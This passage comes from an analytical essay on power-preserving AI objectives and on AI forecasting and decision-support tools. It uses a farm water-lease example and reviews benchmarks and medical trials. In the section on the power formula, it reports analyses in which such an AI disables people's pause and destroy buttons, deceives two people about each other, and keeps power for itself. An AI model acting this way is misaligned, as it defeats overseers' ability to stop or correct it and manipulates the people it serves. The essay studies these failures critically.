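This protects weak people up to a point. With $\xi = 1$, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the loss of the other's only bit. With three people, however, gains to two can outweigh the third's loss. Three people with 1 bit each score about $-0.58$. If one drops to 0 and the others rise to 3 bits, the score rises to $-0.32$, so the AI treats the change as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that the protection holds against gains to $k$ other people if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting someone against gains to 1,023 neighbours would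 require $\xi$ to be at least 10, and the score would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power.

Power also has to last. Heitzig and Potham first score a possible future and then combine the futures that might occur:

$$T = -\log_2 \sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}, \qquad L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-\rho T}\right].$$

The sum runs over the present moment $t$ and every later moment $u$. The AI's own discount factor, $\gamma_r$, lies between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible futures. The axioms leave more open at this stage. Impatience and consistency over time lead to discounting, but the rule about delays allows three forms: a plain discounted sum, one that rewards uneven power over time, and one that penalises it. Heitzig and Potham choose the last, which means $\eta > 0$. They face the same kind of choice with the axioms for uncertainty,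 and choose to penalise risk, with $\rho > 0$. Without discounting and with $\eta = 1$, a population that scores 1 this year and next gets a $T$ of 0, while one that scores 2 and then 0 gets $-0.32$. With $\rho = 1$, an even gamble between $T = 2$ and $T = -2$ is worth about $-1.09$, although its average is 0.

The AI then favours actions that lead to higher long-term power. It chooses action $a$ with probability

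$$\pi_r(a \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[2^{-L(s')}\right].$$

If $\beta_r = 5$ and the AI has only two possible actions, one of them one bit better than the other, it is 32 times as likely to choose the better one and takes the worse one about 3 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham include this randomness deliberately because they expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that always maximised the formula might sacrifice those aspects.

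| Symbol | Permitted values | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | Between 0 and 1 | Slow goals count for more |
| $\zeta$ | Above 1 | Reliability counts for more relative to breadth |
| $\xi$ | Above 0 | The least powerful people get more protection |
| $\gamma_r$ | Between 0 and 1 | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| $\eta$ | Above 0 | Steady power over time counts for more |
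| $\rho$ | Above 0 | The AI avoids uncertain futures more strongly |
| $\beta_r$ | Above 0 | The AI maximises harder |

### What the AI would do

Some of the behaviour that follows looks like good assistance. Suppose that the AI can offer a person $k$ options, each of which meets a different possible goal. The person picks the one they want with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h} + k - 1)$, where a higher $\beta_h$ means that they choose more reliably. More options cover more goals but cause more mistakes, and the best number is about

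$$k^* \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

An AI that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while Heitzig and Potham's AI would stop at 19 options if $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta_h = 3$.

But 19 options is still a strange number to settle on, because the person would get what they wanted only 53 percent of the time. With five options they would get it 83 percent of the time, yet the formula scores five options lower, at 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. If designers raised $\zeta$ to 10, the AI would offer about two options. When designers choose $\zeta$, they are deciding how often a person should fail in return for a wider choice, which is a judgment about what makes a life go well.

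The AI would also sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done and presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an AI that obeys at once gives each goal a capability $C$ of about 0.89. Asking for one confirmation catches most slips and raises $C$ to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower $C$ slightly, so the AI asks once and then obeys, since otherwise the person could attain neither goal. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the AI asked twice with the same numbers because the calculation left out the delay in the final, successful round.

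The AI would also make binding promises. Someone with two unlabelled buttons for giving the AI different tasks can't reliably get either task done, so the AI increases that person's power by labelling the buttons and committing itself to the labels. For similar reasons, Heitzig and Potham expect it to follow useful social norms, such as driving on the same side of the road as everyone else. It would usually divide money equally between two people, but would give it all to one of them if power rises steeply enough with wealth.

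A less welcome result is that the AI may disable the buttons people use to stop it. Suppose people can press one button to pause the AI and another to destroy it. Both buttons add to people's power, but destroying the AI would end its help for good. In one simulation, a person has a power of 100 with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working if it expects the person to use it less than about one time in eleven, and otherwise it may disable that button too.

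The 2025 paper also considers a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. For a person with a power of 100, and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the AI hands over the pill only if the chance that they take it at each step is below about one in a million. This caution seems right for a coma, but the same reasoning applies to anything that permanently removes most of a person's options, including some things people choose to do knowing the consequences.

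The AI may even deceive people. In an example from the same paper, two people can each insist or give way. If both insist, each has a one-in-six chance of reaching their goal. If only one insists, that person is certain to reach theirs and the other has a one-in-three chance. If both give way, each has a three-in-four chance. The AI can make both give way by leading each to expect the other to insist. With $\zeta = 2$ and $\xi = 1$, this raises the score to about $-1.8$, from $-3.3$ when they hold accurate beliefs and one insists. This is the opposite of decision amplification, in which people are supposed to choose well because they understand their situation. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts they will do.

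An AI with this objective can also end up with more power than the people it serves. For example, suppose it finds boxes full of switches, most of which only it can read. It gives people the switches they can read, then moves to the next box and keeps the rest, because handing those over would waste time. This is dangerous if a few of the switches it keeps could destroy the world, because its choices are partly random at any finite $\beta_r$, so there is some chance it will try one of them.

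Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI manipulates beliefs, resists destruction or gains power only when this increases human power overall, so it is unclear whether anyone should object. Their reply depends on the AI measuring human power correctly, and people would need the destroy button most when the AI measures it wrongly.

### Experiments in small worlds

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in which a simulated person in a small grid world wants to reach a particular square, but a locked door blocks the way and only the robot can fetch the key. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points, with $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$. Each time, it learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and step aside.

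So the objective can produce a sequence of helpful actions that nobody specified. But this was an easy case, because opening the door let the person reach many more goals and took nothing away from anyone. The experiment couldn't test the part of the formula that weighs people against each other, because there was only one person in the world. Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating power in larger worlds, and they say that the approach needs to be tested with real people and that independent researchers need to try to break it.

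A second person makes a great difference. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built 400 random grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The assistant can move boxes that block the way and, in some versions, freeze the bystander for three steps. One kind of assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, under a version of Klyubin's measure based on how people actually act. Another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

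| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when the assistant increases the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each row covers 100 worlds, so the figures could easily be off by several points. The differences in the top two rows may be chance, but those in the bottom two are not. Some assistants stood on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. Others used boxes to make a narrow passage and waited in it. When the assistant could freeze people and knew what the user wanted, it froze the bystander whenever the two came close. The assistant that tried to increase empowerment did this less. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because it already expected the bystander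 to wander, so it had less need to stop the bystander.

The comparison with random behaviour makes some of these figures look worse than they are. In one world, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, but the trained one left it alone because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. This is neglect, which is different from obstructing someone by standing on their goal, and people do not usually blame an assistant for failing to help everyone.

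Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that increased the sum of the two people's empowerment. They compared it with the original assistant in 106 worlds where the original had harmed the bystander. The bystander gained in 52 percent of them, with no significant change in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The sum counted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues note that the problem does not specify whether it should. Heitzig and Potham's formula would also account for how empowerment is distributed, whereas a plain sum gives two people with 2 bits and 0 the same total as two people with 1 bit each. Their formula would count the bystander from the start if the designers had put the bystander on the list.

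### The values inside the formula

Designers have to give such an AI a list of possible goals before it can act, and the list can determine what it does. Suppose a family could either keep its farm or move to town, and the AI can make only one of these possible. If the list has one goal for the farm and eight for the town, one for each neighbourhood, then the move is worth $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits and the farm is worth $\log_2 1 = 0$. If it has one goal for the town and eight for the farm, one for each crop, the AI's choice reverses. Dividing an option into more goals therefore has much the same effect as writing down that it matters more.

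Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variations can distort the result. One remedy they suggest is to drop the separate list and treat every state of the world as a possible goal. But someone still has to choose how finely the AI describes the world. If its description includes the positions of all seven switches on the useless board, then each of the 64 arrangements the person can reach becomes a goal. The board is again worth 6 bits, compared with 2.3 for the controls that work, and the AI makes the same mistake as before. To avoid this, someone has to specify that the switches don't matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI might manipulate the choice of goals.

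Treating all goals alike is also a value judgment. It means that the ability to poison a well adds as much to a person's power as the ability to drink from it. The AI's only reason to prevent the poisoning is that it would reduce other people's power. The AI would give no weight to the life of an animal that drank from the well unless some person might want it alive.

People may also reasonably want less power than they could have. Chang's farm family might commit to its land for good and give up every other life it could lead. On Chang's account, this commitment can make staying the best choice, but on Heitzig and Potham's it can only count as a loss of options. The AI would not forbid the commitment, but it might delay it by repeatedly asking the family to confirm, perhaps for years after the family had decided. The calculation about confirmations assumed an AI that cares only about present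 power. The 2025 paper notes that an AI that also values later power would ask more often, because people who have not yet decided still have their options.

The weights between people come from $\xi$ and depend on who is counted. In the formula for $P$, every additional person with limited power lowers the score. Two people with 1 bit each score 0, and adding a third with 1 bit lowers the score to $-0.58$, even though nobody has lost power. This makes no difference if the population is fixed. An AI that could affect how many children people have would need another rule, and Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about population ethics and about who counts as human.

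The model of behaviour is just as influential, because the AI credits people only with what it thinks they can manage. Someone with $\beta_h = 3$ is offered 19 options. If the AI wrongly puts the same person at $\beta_h = 1$, they are offered about two, and may never get to show that they could handle more. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in training could also lead to "wishful thinking", in which an AI adopts convenient beliefs about the world and the people in it. For example, an AI that believed nobody misunderstood its labels would have no reason to improve them.

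So the approach still requires specifying values, but these concern what power is, how to share it and who can use it, rather than what people should have. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this. They call the parameters normative, derive the formula from stated principles, and defend its strong protection of weak people by appealing to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights. They claim only that the AI doesn't need to know what any particular person currently wants. It would need general facts about human goals, its model of behaviour and an understanding of how the world works. This is an advantage when goals change often or people would rather keep them private. As a compromise, they also suggest that the AI could learn which goals are likely and weight them accordingly, but the more it learned, the closer the approach would come to an ordinary assistance game.

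Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could use the formula only as a limit. The AI would help its user in the ordinary way, but only through actions that are not expected to bring long-term human power below its present level. An agent leasing water for a city would look for good deals and reject any that left the farm district with too few options. Under this rule the AI has no reason to collect bits for their own sake, but it could still use worthless ones to offset a real loss, for instance by giving the farmers a hundred new control-panel settings while taking their water.

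Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring for a gradual loss of power using records of what people tried to do. For example, a river authority could compare how often farmers get what they ask the leasing agents for with how often they would get it by chance. If the first figure fell from 90 percent to 60 percent while the second stayed the same, the farmers would be losing control, even if every lease had followed the rules. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would keep this measure out of the agents' training, because an AI rewarded for a measurement has a reason to corrupt it. They do not claim that any of the measures they compare would be a safe objective by itself.

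## Which tools help individuals decide better, and how well do they work?

A farmer with full control of the canal gates can still misjudge the weather, misread a contract or act on a passing mood. Decision amplification relies on tools that make such mistakes rarer, and Forethought has published designs for several. *Design sketches: tools for strategic awareness* (2026) covers forecasts and scenario planning, and *Design Sketches: Angels-on-the-Shoulder* (2026) covers briefings, coaching and warnings. Researchers have tested some parts of these designs, most thoroughly forecasting, and have studied what happens when people combine an AI's judgment with their own.

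### One lease, several tools

Suppose that a city offers a farm family $150,000 a year for three years to leave its hay fields unplanted and send the water downstream. The hay earns $180,000 in a normal year and $60,000 in a year when the irrigation district runs short. If $p$ is the chance of a short year, farming earns on average

$$180{,}000 - 120{,}000\,p,$$

which equals the city's payment when $p = 0.25$. On money alone, the family should sign if it expects a shortage more than one year in four.

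The family types in "Will we run short of water?" A forecasting tool turns this into a question with a definite answer, such as whether the district will deliver less than 60 percent of its usual water by the end of July. It then looks up similar cases, perhaps earlier years with as little mountain snow, and searches for recent news. It returns a probability and explains how the question it answered differs from the one the family had in mind. If the probability is 40 percent, farming would earn $132,000 on average, and the lease looks better. A probability of 30 percent would lead to the same choice, so the forecast doesn't have to be very precise to be useful.

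Companies already sell a version of this. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes one as an ordinary frontier model that a program guides through a long research process, which makes it slower and more expensive than a chatbot. Forethought identifies unfamiliar situations as the main weakness. Language models often fail to detect when questions are unlike those they were trained on, and some of the most important questions are the ones where past cases help least. For example, Colorado River deliveries before 2027 are a weak guide to later ones, because new federal guidelines have cut how much water the lower states may use.

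A single probability also leaves out what the neighbours will do. To explore this, the family describes the offer to a scenario planner. AI models play the city, the district and the other farms, while another model, the game master, determines the result of each move. The planner runs the simulation hundreds of times and looks for patterns. It might report that in 30 percent of runs, so many farms take the city's money that the local hay buyer closes, which would leave the family without a market when the lease ends. The family would then know to call the neighbours before signing.

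The percentages are less reliable than they look. With 500 runs, chance alone moves a result of 30 percent by about 2 points either way. But if the game master makes hay buyers go out of business too easily, the same error affects all 500 runs, and adding more won't reveal it. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can try the method on past events or compare its results with expert forecasts, but Forethought admits that neither test fully separates real insight from a coherent story. Forethought thinks the tool could still be useful if it made people consider more possibilities.

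A briefing tool would put all this into a few pages. It prompts the family to say what matters to them and draws on the contract, their emails and their water records. It sets out who has an interest in the deal, what happened to farms that accepted similar ones, and options the family may have missed, such as leasing half the fields or asking for the right to leave after a year. The family can change an assumption and rerun the analysis. Forethought expects trouble with information that is hard to put into words. For instance, a daughter might come home to farm one day, but no email mentions it. Language models are also better at giving standard advice for standard situations than at analysing an unusual one.

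Suppose the family reads in the briefing that hay fields recover within one season after three dry years. Forethought proposes a tool that traces where a claim came from and shows how well supported it is. The family might click on the claim and find that it comes from a single trial on wetter soil in another state, or from a brochure by the city's water company. The tool might also show that three reports in the briefing rely on the same trial and so amount to one piece of evidence. The family, or someone it trusts, would still have to judge whether a trial on wetter soil applies to its land.

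Coaching deals with a different kind of mistake. Forethought's coach lets the user do most of the talking, repeats back what it has heard and objects when something seems wrong. If the father says that the decision is only about money but keeps mentioning his daughter, the coach might ask whether he would sign if she wanted the farm. He ends up with a clearer view of his own reasons and no recommendation. Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from such questions are among the least likely to ask for them, and thinks this matters most for leaders of governments and AI companies. (A coach that knows someone this well could also steer them, which is a separate problem.)

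The last tool runs in the background and warns the user only when they seem about to make a mistake, such as signing a contract with no exit clause late at night. It would have to be very reliable. If one document in 200 contains a serious mistake, and the tool catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones, it gives about 11 false warnings for every real one, and most people would turn it off.

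The city may get these tools before the family does. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, because the tools take time to learn and may need a lot of computing power. If more computing power keeps improving the forecasts, the richer side will usually know more. A city that expects a drought has more reason to lease water, so the family could treat the offer as evidence of a coming drought and might then hold out for a higher price.

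### AI forecasters and human experts

Forecasting is easier to test than coaching or briefing, because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. The experts did barely better than chance, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better, whom he called superforecasters.

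The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Apart from an adjustment for difficulty, the score is

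$$I = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{B}\right),$$

where $B$ is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 100, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 50. In October 2026, Harford reported these figures:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
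| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language model without special tuning | Just over 61 |

As Harford points out, someone could also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to a list of events that all then happened. Even the best forecasters are far from knowing the future. But the family would otherwise rely on its own guess, and an improvement from 62.8 to 68.8 cuts the average squared error by about 30 percent.

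AI systems quickly caught up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters still beat every model. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction markets, which more often concern one-off events.

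The comparison has a serious weakness because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* stresses. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute itself says grows less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many of the questions test access to data more than judgment, and that if enough systems are tested, one will eventually pass by luck.

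In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the largest of these problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of 0 would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
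|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were ahead in the summer of 2026, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. Individually, people still took the top four places, and six of the top ten. Some sceptics have changed their minds too. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now considers them close. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

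AI forecasters are now roughly as good as small groups of the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They are also far easier to consult. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### Forecasting what a choice would do

The family wants to know what will happen if it signs, which is a harder question than whether there will be a drought. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They expected better measurements within a few months.

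Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose there are 100 struggling farms, each with a 60 percent chance of failing, and 100 healthy farms, each with a 10 percent chance, and that leasing out their water doesn't change these chances. If 80 of the struggling farms and 20 of the healthy ones lease their water, about half the farms that lease will fail, compared with about a fifth of those that don't. A forecaster who says that a farm has a 50 percent chance of failing if it leases is right about farms in general, but the owner of a healthy farm would be making a mistake by turning down the city for this reason.

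The remedy is to forecast separately for each kind of farm. Ten yes-or-no facts about a farm give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no study that shows how well it works. Such studies are hard because nobody can rerun history. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

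Researchers can also check AI forecasts against randomised experiments, which measure what a policy or treatment causes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) used 1,459 questions to test how well AI could predict experimental results in 36 papers. The forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect found in other papers, and they tended to be better when the description of the experiment was longer. This is encouraging for a tool that compares options, although an expert who knows the subject is harder to beat than a guess of zero. Vivalt argues that decision-makers often have no experiment to consult, in which case AI only needs to do better than human forecasts.

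AI forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress, the subject that matters most to people who want these tools for safety. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one in September.

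### Whether access to forecasts improves people's own

An accurate forecaster helps people only if they use it well. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) tested 991 people who could consult an AI assistant while making forecasts. Those with the stronger assistant were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than a comparison group with a weaker one. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the gain appeared even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident, and that the experiment doesn't show what caused the gain. People may have argued with the assistant and thought harder, or they may have copied its numbers.

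The difference matters for decision amplification because someone who copies gets a better forecast but adds nothing of their own to it and can't tell when it's wrong. Harford also thinks much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it. Tetlock and two co-authors found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, and Harford suspects this is because good forecasting requires an open mind. Reading a percentage from a screen is unlikely to have the same effect.

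### When two judgments beat one

Researchers speak of complementarity when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The simplest case is an average of two equally good estimates. If the errors of each have variance $s^2$, and $r$ is the correlation between them, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}.$$

A second opinion is valuable mainly when its errors differ from those of the first. If the errors are unrelated, $r = 0$ and averaging the two estimates halves the variance. At $r = 0.9$, averaging removes only 5 percent of the variance, and at $r = 1$ it removes none, because both estimates always make the same mistake.

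The same arithmetic applies to a crowd. For $N$ people, the variance of the average is $s^2[1+(N-1)r]/N$, which cannot fall below $rs^2$. If 1,000 farmers all consult the same AI and their errors become correlated at 0.3, their average forecast is about as good as that of three farmers who think independently. Everyone who relies on that average, for example through the price of leased water, is then worse informed than they would expect from 1,000 forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence because many people privately consult one source that seems authoritative and is always available.

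When two forecasts differ in accuracy, a plain average can be worse than the better forecast alone. Suppose the father's forecasts of his water deliveries are typically off by 10 percent and the AI's by 5 percent, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average is typically off by $\sqrt{(10^2+5^2)/4} \approx 5.6$ percent, so the father would do better to use only the AI's forecast. But if he gives his own forecast a weight of one-fifth, the error falls to about 4.5 percent, which is better than either forecast alone. His knowledge still helps if he gives it the right weight, which shrinks as the AI improves.

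*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can improve a group's forecast more than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the others. But variety doesn't make up for poor forecasts. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

Developers could try to deliberately make an AI's errors differ from people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes prompts for this, including an instruction to predict whether human forecasts will be too high or too low and shift the model's own forecast the opposite way. If that brought the correlation between human and AI errors to −0.5, averaging the two forecasts would cut the error variance to a quarter. However, the shifted forecast would mislead anyone who read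 it alone, and the shift would stop helping once people learned to correct their own errors.

In practice, people often get the weights wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that MIT Sloan describes as the first large meta-analysis of the question, pooled 106 experiments and compared each combination with whichever partner did better alone. On average the combination did worse. The shortfall was in decisions, while creative work looked more promising. Combining the two tended to help where people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI alone did better. People with AI still usually did better than people without it, so the finding is a reason not to assume that a team must be best, but little reason to avoid giving people AI.

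The experiments predate the models of 2026. Researchers have since tended to study what makes a combination succeed, and one answer is to weight judgments by confidence. In the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, Felipe Yáñez and colleagues combined human and machine judgments with a formula that gives more weight to those made with more confidence. The combined judgments were better than either partner's alone, even on tasks where the AI already outperformed the people.

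This fits with Vaccaro and colleagues' result if people know useful things but misjudge how much weight to give them. A formula can then get more out of a person's judgment than the person can. That is awkward for decision amplification when the formula makes the choice, but easier to accept when it only produces an estimate that feeds into the decision. The family could use a formula to combine their forecast for the coming water year with the AI's, and then decide about the lease themselves.

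### Hearing the same evidence twice

A person may also fail to notice that an AI's answer is based on information they already have. Suppose the father has read the snow reports and is 80 percent sure of a shortage, or odds of 4 to 1. He asks an AI that has read the same reports, and its estimate is also 80 percent. If he treats this as fresh evidence, he multiplies his odds by 4, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94 percent sure. He may now feel too certain to call the district, even though he has learned nothing new.

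Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, studied this mistake, building on *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). In their model, a person and an AI each hold several pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Each side's evidence adds up to a number, $\ell_H$ for the person and $\ell_A$ for the AI, which is positive if it favours yes. Someone who ignores the overlap answers yes when

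$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A > 0,$$

where $\beta$ is their trust in the AI. The shared evidence then counts too heavily against whatever only one of them knows. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than without it.

Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how much evidence each side has. Kong and colleagues prove that when the overlap is large, someone who ignores it does better with the AI than without it only if

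$$\tau_A > \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta}\,\tau_H.$$

With full trust ($\beta = 1$) and an overlap of 0.9, the person and the AI do best together when the AI has between 80 and about 107 percent as much evidence as the person. Kong and colleagues recommend withholding the AI's advice below that range and letting the AI decide above it.

Some distrust can protect people here. If the person trusts the AI half as much, the AI starts to help once it has 60 percent as much evidence, because the person gives the repeated part less weight. But distrust also leads people to underuse a strong AI's advice. The right amount of trust therefore depends on the AI and the person using it.

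In the model, relying on an unhelpful AI adds fairly few wrong answers. Someone who is right 76 percent of the time alone is right about 75 percent of the time with the least helpful AI, given full trust and an overlap of 0.9. MIT's press release, which WebWire carried as *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, says that a team can do worse than either partner would alone, but under the paper's main theorem the team always does at least as well as the weaker partner. False confidence may do more damage than wrong answers, for instance when a radiologist takes an AI's agreement as confirmation of a mistaken diagnosis and orders no further tests. The press release suggests that in such cases the software could show how uncertain its answer is and prompt the radiologist to look elsewhere. A tool that traces claims to their source would also help prevent false confidence, since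 it could show the father that he and the AI had read the same reports.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Among the usable answers, accuracy rose from 61 percent alone to 82 percent with AI. People working with GPT-4o got 85.1 percent right, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4 percent. People working with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b got 79.5 percent right and Llama alone got 78.7 percent, a difference too small to show which did better.

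People in this experiment lost accuracy mostly by ignoring good advice, not by double-counting. When they and GPT-4o disagreed, they took its answer 70 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that took it 92 percent of the time, and accuracy rose to 87.7 percent. People gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the weight it deserved, and at that level of trust, the model predicts harm from double-counting only when the overlap exceeds about 86 percent. The overlap was about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama.

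The same rule made results with Llama slightly worse. The rule used only the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on each question, whereas people could read the AI's explanation and judge whether it made sense. Their judgment helped, but it helped more with the weaker model, and both were far behind the best models of late 2026.

Double-counting may matter more for experts than for people answering quiz questions online, because an expert and an AI often study the same material. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, a centre that studies the digital economy, reports that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and an AI's. The researcher suggests training people to reason better about probabilities and designing AI with its human users in mind. Kong and colleagues' version of the second idea is to train AI to supply what its users are likely to miss,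 which can make the human-AI team more accurate even if the AI is no more accurate on its own.

### Two results from medicine

AI can help radiologists detect breast cancer more accurately. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though this could be chance. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to interim results reported by the news service ecancer (2026).

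One possible reason is that two radiologists with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so a second human reader adds less than an AI that makes different mistakes. The trial can't confirm this. It also had no group whose scans only the AI read, so while it shows that AI helps radiologists, it can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than the AI alone.

In simulated cases, an AI system diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians did. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

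Suppose that a physician reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 of the hard cases and has the final say. The system is right in 83 and wrong in 17. To break even, the physician must correct a share of the mistakes that is $83/17 \approx 4.9$ times as large as the share of correct diagnoses they replace with wrong ones. If they replace one in ten correct diagnoses, they must correct almost half of the mistakes. That would be hard for physicians who got 36 percent right on their own, although spotting someone else's error may be easier than finding the diagnosis oneself. If the system improved to 95 percent, the ratio would rise from 4.9 to 19.

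On cases like these, accuracy is no longer a good general reason to let a physician make the final diagnosis, though it can still be a reason with particular patients. In the simulation, the system could get the facts it needed through questions. A real patient may hide how much they drink, and a physician in the room might notice. A hospital could let physicians overrule the system when they can name a fact it didn't have, and check afterwards how often they were right.

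The result has less bearing on what the patient should do next. A diagnosis is correct or incorrect, but no test can settle whether two more years of life are worth constant pain. The patient needs the most accurate diagnosis available and can then decide about the operation. Similarly, the farm family can accept that an AI knows more about next year's water and still decide for itself whether to go on farming.

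This division gives whoever settles the facts considerable influence over the choice. The lease made financial sense if the chance of a shortage was above 25 percent, so an AI that said 30 percent when the truth was 20 would in effect have made the decision. The family can protect itself by comparing the AI's past forecasts with what happened. This works for yearly water deliveries, but not for forecasts that can't be checked until it is too late.

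People may also want to keep the final say in case the system has a fault that its past record doesn't show, but they would have to accept more ordinary mistakes. If a physician's corrections lowered accuracy on the hard cases from 83 to 78 percent, there would be 50 more wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 of those cases. The extra errors would continue every year, whether or not the fault existed.

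## How can tools help dispersed people decide together?

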